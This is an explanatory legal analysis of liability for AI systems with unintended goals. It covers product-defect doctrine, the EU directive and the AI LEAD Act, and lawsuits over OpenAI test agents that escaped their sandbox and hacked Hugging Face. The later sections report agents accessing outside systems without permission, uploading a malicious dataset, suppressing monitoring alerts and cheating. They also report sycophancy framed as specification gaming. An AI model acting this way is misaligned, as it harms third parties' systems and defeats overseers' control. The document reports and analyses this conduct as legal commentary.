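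In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. In the version where the user only asked for money, the company had skipped security evaluations. Participants rated the company and the AI about equally as causes of the loss. Adding the company substantially lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the company had learned from its tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway. Ratings of the company for causation and blame did not differ significantly between the two versions.

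If jurors think the same way, a developer may gain little sympathy by not having looked for a danger, which would weaken the incentive that worries Rane. This inference is tentative because the user's conduct also differed between the versions. The high blame ratings for the AI are harder to interpret, since a jury cannot order an AI system to pay. Jurors might transfer that blame to the developer or treat the loss as nobody's fault, and the experiments did not test which. The participants also heard no lawyers, did not deliberate, and considered a financial loss instead of an injury. Most importantly, they read that the missing evaluations could have predicted the failure, which the two sides would dispute in a real trial.

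## Is an unintended goal a product defect?

A developer that took every reasonable precaution should win a negligence case but may still have to pay the injured worker if its robot was defective. The United States and the European Union define a defect differently, and a learned goal fits the European definition more easily.

### Manufacturing defects

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, divides product defects into those of manufacture, design and warning in its summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. According to CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, US courts have widely adopted this division, though the Restatement's approach to design has been controversial.

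Under section 2, which OpenCasebook quotes, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". This category would suit the worker best, because the developer's care is no defence. It also seems to fit, because the developer intended the robot to go to the blue bay, but it goes to the loading door.

Whether the robots have a manufacturing defect depends on what the court takes their intended design to be. They all depart from it if it is the behaviour the developer wanted, but none do if it is the set of parameters the developer approved. The developer would argue that every robot it sold contains an exact copy of those parameters, whereas a typical manufacturing defect is a crack in one bottle that the other bottles lack. But a manufacturing defect can also affect every item in a batch, as when a factory contaminates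 medicine.

Calling the robot's behaviour a manufacturing defect because it differs from what its designers wanted would stretch that category too far. Suppose a carmaker intends its brakes to stop a car within 40 metres, but its engineers miscalculate and every car needs 60. Lawyers would call this a design defect. If missing the designer's aim were enough for a manufacturing defect, almost every design mistake would be one, and the separate rules on design would have little left to cover. A court would therefore probably treat the robot's learned goal as a matter of design.

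The worker's argument is stronger if the training run was unusual. Training often starts from random parameters, so the same procedure can produce different policies. Suppose the developer ran the procedure 20 times, 19 of the policies went to the bay wherever it was, and the company happened to sell the other one. That robot resembles a product from a bad batch, because it departs from what the process normally produces.

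### Design defects

A design is defective under section 2 if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Because the risks must be foreseeable, much of the argument about negligence applies here too, including the question of how generally to describe the danger.

An alternative design is harder to identify for a trained robot than for a ladder. An engineer can draw a better rung, but nobody can write out the parameters of a better robot, because the developer wrote the training process rather than the behaviour. The worker can still propose a different training process or different hardware.

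| Alternative design | How the worker could show that it works | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Train with the bay in varied places | Retrain the robot several times and test each version | A little variation may not be enough |
| Program a fixed route | Point to existing robots that follow one | Customers lose flexibility |
| Stop the robot when people are near | Fit a scanner and repeat the trip | Cost and frequent stops |
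| Confine the robot to a mapped area | Repeat the trip with the map in place | Customers must redraw the map after every change |

The scanner is probably the worker's best choice because it would have prevented the injury whatever the robot had learned. Retraining is also practical for a small system. If 18 of 20 retrained robots went to the bay, an expert could say the alternative training would probably have prevented the accident. A plaintiff could not afford to repeat the training of a leading language model, and would more likely propose a filter, tighter limits on the model's tools, or some further training.

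Most states require the plaintiff to show an alternative design in ordinary design cases. Some instead weigh a product's risks against its benefits, and a few ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California uses both approaches. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help the worker considerably, because the developer has the training records and the expertise. The consumer expectations test also favours the worker, since people who work beside a parcel robot don't expect it to drive into them. That test is less useful for a general-purpose agent, because people have not yet settled what to expect of one.

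The Restatement also lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and other causes do not fully explain this one. The worker would not have to prove whether the robot was seeking the door, the daylight or the noise of trucks. But people sometimes step in front of machines that are working properly, so the inference would be much stronger if the robot's records showed it driving past the blue bay with the parcel still on board.

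### Warnings

US law generally requires a developer to warn only about risks that it knew or should have known about, and a developer that does not know its robot seeks doors cannot warn anyone about that. But the developer knew that it had trained the robot in one building, where the bay was beside the door. It could have told customers this and advised them to test the robot with nobody nearby if their building had a different layout. A customer who followed that advice would have found the problem on the first trip.

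A general notice that AI systems can behave unexpectedly would help much less, because it would not tell the customer what to check. Even a good warning would have reached the employer first, and the worker would have depended on the employer to act on it. The Restatement does not treat warnings as a substitute for a reasonably safe design, so a developer that could easily have fitted a scanner should not avoid liability by giving a warning instead.

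### Is software a product?

The robot is a physical object, so its seller cannot seriously deny that it is a product, but developers of chatbots and software agents can credibly argue that theirs are not. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things only where people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Courts have also generally refused to apply product liability to ideas and words.

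In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character A.I., an app in which users talk with chatbot characters, after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed. It ruled that the app was a product insofar as her claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included characters programmed with human mannerisms and a failure to check users' ages.

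Commentators disagree about how much the ruling decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defendants' categorical argument about software, while Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* describes the product question as still open. "Open" understates the ruling, which classified the app as a product for some claims. But the court was deciding only whether the case could continue, assuming the mother's allegations were true, and the parties later settled.

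The court's distinction works well for missing age checks, because somebody decided to leave them out. A learned tendency is harder to classify. If a model learns to flatter its users, no employee chose that tendency, and it appears only in text, which looks like expression. But the tendency shapes every conversation and results from the training process, so it seems closer to design than to any particular idea.

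Pending cases may depend on this. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" harmed users by reinforcing their delusions. Flattery could be a form of specification gaming, since a model rewarded for answers that people like may learn to please them instead of helping them. The plaintiffs would not need to prove that explanation if they could show that OpenAI could have trained or tested the model differently.

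In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. California courts have not given a clear answer. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 verdict that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing addictive features, though the court in that case declined to extend product liability to such features.

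*Garcia* also matters for companies that supply models to others. The court let the mother sue Google as a component maker because she alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and taken a substantial part in integrating it. By the same reasoning, a worker might sue both a robot's manufacturer and the company that supplied its model. The supplier would probably answer that the robot learned the wrong goal from the manufacturer's own training, which took place in a single building.

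### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle the dispute by making every AI system a product under federal law. Its definition covers systems that act for "human- or machine-defined objectives". A defendant therefore could not escape the definition by arguing that no human had defined the system's objective, as it might try to do under the U.S. Code's definition.

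The bill also addresses designs that nobody wrote. It defines "design" to include the choice of training data, training, testing and fine-tuning, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". But it describes those behaviours as part of the "usual result" of development, so a developer whose robot came from the one bad run in 20 could argue that the robot's goal was not the usual result. The bill's separate rule for products in a "defective condition" might still cover that robot.

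Under that rule, a developer is strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it "exercised all possible care". Other provisions cover careless design, careless warnings and broken promises about the product. A plaintiff alleging a defective design must normally prove that there was a reasonable alternative design, and the bill ties this requirement to the claim for careless design. It is not clear from the bill whether the requirement also applies to strict liability claims about design. If it does, the worker gains less from strict liability than the phrase "all possible care" suggests.

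The provision on promises may be unusually helpful when a system has learned an unintended goal. If the sales brochure says that the robot takes parcels to the blue bay, that statement is a warranty, and the developer has breached it if the robot goes to the loading door instead. The injured worker would have to prove that the breach caused the injury, but would not have to explain the robot's training. Buyers can already sue over broken warranties under state law. The bill would create a similar federal claim for anyone harmed, though a cautious developer could respond by promising less.

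Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* notes that the AI LEAD Act would apply to suits filed after its enactment even if the harm came earlier, which raises questions of fairness. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as only introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

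New proposals followed the summer's incidents. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate bill would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

### The EU asks what safety people may expect

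The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the old rules still govern earlier products. The EU corrected this date in May 2026 because the original date, 9 December, would have left products first sold on that day under neither set of rules.

Under the EU directive, software is a product. According to recital 13, this is true whether the software is on a device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so disputes about whether a chatbot's words are its design or its content could arise in Europe too.

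The directive has one test, where American law has three. A product is defective if it is less safe than people may rightly expect, or than the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, and considers among other things the product's design, its instructions and its "reasonably foreseeable use". The product's behaviour doesn't have to be foreseeable. The customer used the robot to carry parcels between a rack and a bay, which its manufacturer certainly foresaw, and the public may expect such a robot not to run people over.

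An unintended goal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a defect. A robot that takes every parcel to the wrong shelf has the wrong goal but may be safe, while one that behaves exactly as its manufacturer wanted may be defective if the manufacturer wanted it to drive too fast. This makes the worker's case simpler, because a court can find the robot defective without deciding what goal it was pursuing.

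Two provisions deal with learning more directly. Courts must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. Recital 32, in the Council of the European Union's copy, says that people may expect manufacturers to design software that prevents hazardous behaviour. It concludes that manufacturers who give a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should still have to pay for the harm.

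The recital discusses learning after sale, so although it appears to describe goal misgeneralization, it does not fit the robot, whose parameters were fixed before it left the factory. The worker does not need the recital, since the robot was already unsafe when the manufacturer sold it. The recital may matter more for agents that change in use. In Vaid's experiments, agents began to cheat after reading one another's records, even though their weights never changed, and a court could reasonably say that such agents had the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. However, a recital only helps to interpret the articles, and under Article 10 the claimant must still prove a defect.

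Warnings protect a manufacturer less in the EU than in the United States. Under Recital 31 of the EU Product Liability Directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by "listing all conceivable side effects". A line in the manual about unintended goals would therefore not protect a robot's manufacturer.

### Getting the evidence

The worker has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Claimants in many European countries have had no equivalent of American discovery, which obliges each side to hand over relevant documents. Article 9 of the directive gives them something similar. Once a claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets.

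The robot's manufacturer might have to produce the reward function, plans of the training building, test results and delivery records. Recital 42 extends the duty to new documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying existing evidence, but it does not mention running new experiments. That omission hardly matters for the robot, because the worker's expert can borrow one from the warehouse and test it with the bay moved. A claimant harmed by a cloud model would want the developer to run it again under the same conditions, which the directive does not clearly require.

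If the evidence is still insufficient, the court may have to presume part of the case. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

| The court presumes | When | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Useful if it withholds the training plans |
| A defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Possible, for instance under the new machinery rules |
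| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary conditions | Doubtful, since the robot drove skilfully |
| The causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Likely, once the worker has proved the defect |
| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or the link is likely | Possible, though a simple test may be available |

The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove seems designed for machine learning, which recital 48 names as an example of complex technology. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its characteristics make the case hard to prove. This would help most when a large model has caused harm and nobody can explain why. It may help the injured worker less, because a manufacturer could point out that moving the bay is not difficult.

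The presumption that a product is defective if it breaks safety rules will become more useful once the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems begin, in December 2027 at the earliest. Under the directive, compliance exempts a manufacturer from liability only if following a legal requirement caused the defect.

### Goals that appear after the sale

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. The robot's manufacturer might argue that there was no defect until the customer moved the bay. That argument is weak because the robot already had the tendency that appeared in the new building.

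The defence is stronger for a robot that keeps learning in the warehouse and acquires the wrong goal there. But under the directive, the manufacturer loses the defence if the defect comes from software within its control. Software counts as within its control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. Recital 50 expressly includes defects that arise after sale from machine-learning algorithms. So for most connected products, a manufacturer cannot blame a harmful goal on learning that happened after sale.

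The manufacturer also remains liable for a defect caused by a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety", provided that the updates were within its control. If it learned that robots in other warehouses were heading for the doors, and could send out a correction but did not, it could no longer argue that the robot was not defective when sold. The recital on this point mainly discusses cybersecurity and states that the directive creates no obligation to provide updates. A manufacturer might therefore try to confine the rule to security flaws, though the article contains no such limit.

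Under recital 40, if continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats the product as newly on the market from that moment. That restarts the ten-year period after which an injured person normally loses the right to claim. The period doesn't restart this way for a robot with fixed parameters. If such a robot works well beside a loading door for eleven years and then injures someone after the customer moves the bay, the directive offers no compensation unless some other substantial modification has restarted the period.

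### Can a wrong goal still be undiscoverable?

The manufacturer's most important defence is the development risks defence, which applies if the manufacturer proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to recital 52, the standard is the "most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", so the manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant.

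This defence should fail for the warehouse robot, because Langosco and colleagues had published their experiments years earlier and anyone could have discovered the defect by moving the bay. The second reason is enough on its own. The defence depends on whether somebody could have found the defect, which is different from foreseeability, or what a careful developer would have expected. Even a goal that surprises every expert in the field is discoverable if an ordinary test would have revealed it.

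The emergent misalignment experiments show that testing can reveal a behavior that nobody predicted. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, a developer could plausibly have said that nobody expected training on insecure code to make a model hostile in conversations unrelated to code. But the developer could have discovered the hostility by asking the model a few questions about other topics.

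The manufacturer has a better argument for the defence when a large model can recognise tests, because there may be no available method that would reliably reveal its unintended goal. But it is already well known that training can produce such goals. Whether the defence applies therefore depends on whether the manufacturer must show that it could not have discovered this general kind of defect, or only that it could not have discovered the defect in this particular model.

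An English court faced a similar question under the old directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some donated blood was infected but had no test to show which bags. The judge held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can tell which items are affected. On that reasoning, the defence would rarely cover misgeneralized goals in AI, since the risk is now well known.

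The comparison is imperfect because the blood the patients received differed from other bags and carried a specific known virus, whereas an unintended goal can take many forms and every copy of a model may share it. A manufacturer could argue that "training may teach a wrong goal" is so general that treating it as a known risk would abolish the defence for machine learning. That may be the better result, because a company that sells a system it knows it cannot fully test has chosen to take the risk. But the judgment binds no court in the EU today, and the directive's reference to discovering "the defectiveness" supports either reading.

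The timing rule also disadvantages manufacturers. The article refers to knowledge at the time of sale *or* while the product was in the manufacturer's control, while recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If courts require the defect to have been undiscoverable throughout that period, a company that can update its model must keep up with new research and user reports. A new method for detecting hidden goals could end the defence for models already on sale.

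The defence may also vary by country. Member states that already impose liability for development risks may keep doing so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg, for example, excluded the defence under the old directive. Other states may remove it for particular categories of product if they can justify this in the public interest, and a state could try to do so for AI systems.

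### National law and the withdrawn directive

The new rules apply through national law, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law, so a claimant might temporarily lack the new disclosure rights and presumptions. States have little freedom to vary the directive's rules, because it forbids both stricter and weaker ones unless it provides otherwise.

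In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

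The withdrawal does not affect the worker's claim against the robot's manufacturer. It matters more to people whose losses fall outside product liability, or who want to sue a careless deployer that did not make the product. They must rely on national fault rules, which vary and may require them to prove how a model's training led to its behaviour.

### Losses and systems outside the rules

Product liability in both places mainly protects people's bodies and property, while many unintended goals cause other kinds of loss.

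| Loss from an AI system's unintended goal | EU directive | Ordinary US product liability |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's injury | Covered | Covered |
| Damage to the employer's racks | Not covered | Usually covered |
| Destruction of somebody's family photographs | Covered | Uncertain |
| A company's costs after a break-in that damaged nothing | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| Unfair rejection of a job applicant | Not covered by itself | Usually not covered |

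Only natural persons can recover under the directive. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes and purely financial loss. The European Union also distinguishes the destruction of data from leaks, for which people have separate rights under privacy law. Hugging Face could not use the directive for several of these reasons, and also because the attack happened months before the rules began.

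The AI LEAD Act defines harm more broadly, including financial and reputational injury, and the heading of its main liability provision refers to "harm to business or consumer". But the clause on who can sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A court might read the bill's definition of "claimant", which includes companies, as allowing companies to sue, but a company in Hugging Face's position could not count on that.

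Both systems also require that a product has reached somebody. In the United States, strict product liability applies to those who sell or otherwise distribute products commercially, so it does not cover a research model that stays inside the company. The AI LEAD Act counts people who develop AI for their own use as "developers", but it refers to the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution".

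The EU directive is slightly wider. A company that builds a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and the first commercial use of a product in the Union counts as putting it into service. A company that used an unreleased robot in its own EU warehouse could therefore be liable to an injured visitor. But a manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer could plausibly argue that a test is not commercial use, and a test on servers outside the Union might not count as use in the Union. For harm from a model still being tested, negligence remains the more promising claim.

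## What do the first lawsuits over autonomous AI agents argue?

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants in civil cases from blaming an AI system's autonomy, so a company whose agents break into somebody else's computers cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own. The first lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face relies on this rule, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which began as Assembly Bill 316. The state's own lawsuit, which followed seven weeks later, makes a different argument.

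### What a defendant can still say

Subdivision (b), as reproduced by FindLaw, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had chatbots in mind. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, she cites cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

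Subdivision (c) leaves a defendant plenty to argue. It preserves any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". For the warehouse robot, the result would probably look like this:

| What the developer might argue | Still allowed? |
|---|---|
| The robot chose the loading door, and we did not | No |
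| Nobody could have expected a robot to learn to seek doors | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| We tested the robot as carefully as anyone would | Yes, since the worker has to prove carelessness anyway |
| The customer put the bay at the wrong end of the hall | Yes, as comparative fault |
| A falling rack, not the robot, injured the worker | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| The robot deserves 60% of the blame | No, since a robot is not a legal person or entity |

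A developer therefore may not argue to a jury that it isn't liable simply because its AI system had a goal nobody specified. It may still offer that goal as evidence that the injury was unforeseeable, by arguing that nobody could have expected training to produce such a goal, though jurors may not see much difference between the two arguments.

Causation is harder to resolve. Tort law sometimes excuses a defendant when an unexpected later event, called a superseding cause, breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A developer might argue that the robot's choice of the door was a superseding cause, and cite the words in subdivision (c) that preserve evidence on causation. But subdivision (c) preserves only "other" defences, and this argument amounts to the autonomy defence. A court should probably let the developer show that a hacker or a broken sensor caused the trip,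 but not that the robot's own decision did.

The section may change little in an ordinary negligence case, because few judges would have let a manufacturer blame its machine anyway. It could matter more where liability depends on the defendant having *done* something, such as entering a computer system.

### Who "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this seems to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

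LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's anti-hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of its argument. LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused somebody or something to access them. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", apparently the malicious dataset the agents uploaded.

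Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the word "knowingly" is the main difficulty for the lawsuit. To address this, LASST alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The evidence about the agents is strong. LASST quotes METR's finding that some of them described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", and another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". But a court would have to hold that a company knows what its software has written even if no employee has read it, which would be a large step in a case about a criminal statute.

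The evidence about OpenAI's staff raises the more familiar question of what they had to know. Under California's Penal Code, a defendant acts knowingly if they know the facts that make the act an offence, even if they don't know it is illegal. Here the relevant fact would be that OpenAI's agents were entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says nobody at the company knew the agents had done this to Hugging Face until 20 July, after the attack had ended.

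LASST therefore relies on earlier events. It alleges that OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, two days after taking the server that the agents had compromised offline. It also cites OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the argument as being about agents that OpenAI "knew were running amok".

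The restart is LASST's strongest evidence. It supports a charge of carelessness well, but it is weaker evidence of wilful blindness because OpenAI rebuilt the server before resuming, which suggests it believed it had fixed the problem. LASST's case would be much stronger if internal messages showed that somebody suspected the agents were attacking outsiders and chose not to check. LASST also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. But that attack came to light only after July, so it shows what the agents were doing but not what the staff knew.

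### Can barring a defence supply the missing knowledge?

According to Bot Mutiny, LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible for the harm because it built and used the agents. LASST cites section 1714.46, but that section only removes one possible defense and does not make anyone responsible.

The difference matters because "knowingly" is part of what LASST must prove. If a plaintiff offers no evidence of knowledge, the defendant can win without raising any defence. Suppose a burglar's landlord is sued for knowingly harbouring stolen goods, and a statute forbids the landlord to blame the burglar. The plaintiff must still show that the landlord knew about the goods.

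LASST has a reasonable textual reply. The section provides that autonomy "shall not be a defense" and adds that the defendant "may not assert" it. LASST could read the second phrase as a wider ban that would stop OpenAI from mentioning the agents' autonomy even to contest an element of the claim. OpenAI then could not explain its ignorance by saying that the agents had acted alone.

This reading would not establish knowledge, though it has some appeal because the second phrase otherwise adds nothing. OpenAI could say that no employee knew of the attack without relying on the agents' autonomy. The section also concerns who *caused* a harm and does not mention anyone's state of mind. If the legislature had wanted to treat developers as knowing whatever their systems do, it could have said so.

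Section 1714.46 is more useful for connecting OpenAI to the other half of the offence, the act of hacking. Section 502 applies to someone who accesses a system *or causes it to be accessed*. OpenAI might otherwise have argued that it didn't cause the access, because the agents formed the plan and carried it out. Section 1714.46 makes that argument very difficult, but LASST must still prove the mental element with evidence about people.

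### The detour through unfair competition

Section 502 lets the owner of a computer sue over an intrusion, but LASST does not own the computers. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice for breaking another law. A private plaintiff can obtain an injunction or restitution under this law but not damages, and LASST does not ask for damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said the group went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting.

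Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice. LASST alleges that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident, and that it has given three such briefings.

California case law gives this argument some support. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court accepted that as a loss, provided that the organisation was pursuing an existing mission and the time was separate from preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI will probably say that LASST exists to bring lawsuits and that briefing people about AI incidents is its normal work. It could add that the agents never harmed LASST, which chose to hold the briefings. Section 1714.46 allows that last argument, which is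 about causation. The doctors' association faced similar objections and won, though the insurer's policy directly affected the association's members.

LASST also alleges an *unfair* practice, which does not depend on section 502. OpenAI and other technology leaders had published a letter urging organisations to prioritise cyber defence. LASST calls OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" fundamentally unfair, meaning that OpenAI runs the risky tests and others pay for protection. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against the reasons for it. Under that test, LASST would not need to show that anybody knew about the attack, so the unfairness claim could survive even if the claim under the hacking law fails, but judges would have much less guidance in deciding it.

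### What would the injunction forbid?

LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer system without authorisation, including through agents that it develops or uses. The word "knowingly" creates the same difficulty for the order as for the claim. If another group of agents broke into a hospital's computers while OpenAI's staff suspected nothing, OpenAI would say that it had not acted knowingly and so had obeyed the order.

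Whitmer told Axios that an injunction could encourage OpenAI and the industry to change how they develop AI. An order that set rules for the tests would do this more reliably. A judge could require OpenAI to cut test machines off from the internet, or to stop a test when an agent leaves its sandbox. An inspector could check compliance with either order without determining what anyone knew or what goals the agents were pursuing.

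### The Attorney General's case

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the same two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, in the same court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Bonta does not need to show that the state lost any money.

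Bonta also uses the word "knowingly", but for a claim that is much easier to prove. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly *developed* advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. OpenAI has already acknowledged running the agents without some safeguards. It will dispute that the remaining protections were inadequate, but it can hardly deny knowing which ones it had removed.

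Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI knows its models "do not behave predictably". Both claims can be true, just as a dog's owner can know that the dog is unpredictable and still foresee that it will bite somebody if the gate is open. But Bonta needs the court to describe the danger generally, as agents escaping and attacking someone, rather than as an attack on Hugging Face.

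The complaint attributes the models' destructive and deceptive actions to attempts "to complete their assigned tasks". It presents the attack as a bad way of pursuing a goal that OpenAI had set. It omits the possibility, raised in OpenAI's own review, that training had reinforced cheating. Bonta does not need that theory, and arguing it would start a dispute between experts that the state can avoid.

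"Entirely foreseeable" is probably too strong. The complaint itself alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew of the danger, but if it missed them, it may only have been careless. That difference could affect the nuisance claim in particular.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). A blocked road is a traditional example. Bonta considers OpenAI's practices a nuisance because they could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

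California courts have applied the doctrine to commercial products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld much of a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. The state had to prove that the companies knew the paint would create a hazard, but not that they intended to poison anyone. By analogy, the state would have to prove what OpenAI's people knew about the danger of their tests, and the agents' intentions would not matter.

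The analogy is limited because lead paint was still on the walls of many homes, whereas Hugging Face had cut off the intruders months before Bonta sued. The state must therefore show a continuing danger, and the other incidents could help it do so. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists alleged cases involving RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some agents allegedly reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Bonta also notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

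OpenAI could answer that its tests are useful, since nobody can measure a dangerous capability while safeguards hide it. A court can consider that benefit when deciding whether an interference is unreasonable. But OpenAI could have gotten the same benefit by removing the model's safeguards inside a better sandbox.

Other courts may be less receptive. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to extend public nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids, partly because it did not want the doctrine to replace product liability law. OpenAI will probably make a similar argument about AI.

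### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control, how many tests OpenAI ran and when the incidents happened. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about before July 2026 can help show that the attack was foreseeable, though later ones are relevant to whether the danger continues. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, so the state may not have the dates either.

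The gap between 80 and 27 is more useful for the claim that OpenAI misled the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure sandboxes and constant oversight while breaking its own internal policies. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show that such statements were likely to deceive people, but it doesn't have to prove intent. A judge can decide whether the statements were likely to deceive by comparing what OpenAI said with what it did.

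The choice of theory also affects the money at stake. The state wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. With two defendants, the maximum penalty is

$2,500 × 2 × number of violations.

At $5,000 per violation, penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents, or $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 agents. If it instead counted every misleading statement that reached a Californian, a million of them would bring the total to $5 billion. Courts can set much lower amounts per violation, but they do count misleading statements individually. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI's statements about safety could therefore cost it far more than the hacking.

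### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has so far replied mainly through its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who called the attack "a serious incident" and LASST's lawsuit "completely without merit", but gave no legal reason for dismissing the suit.

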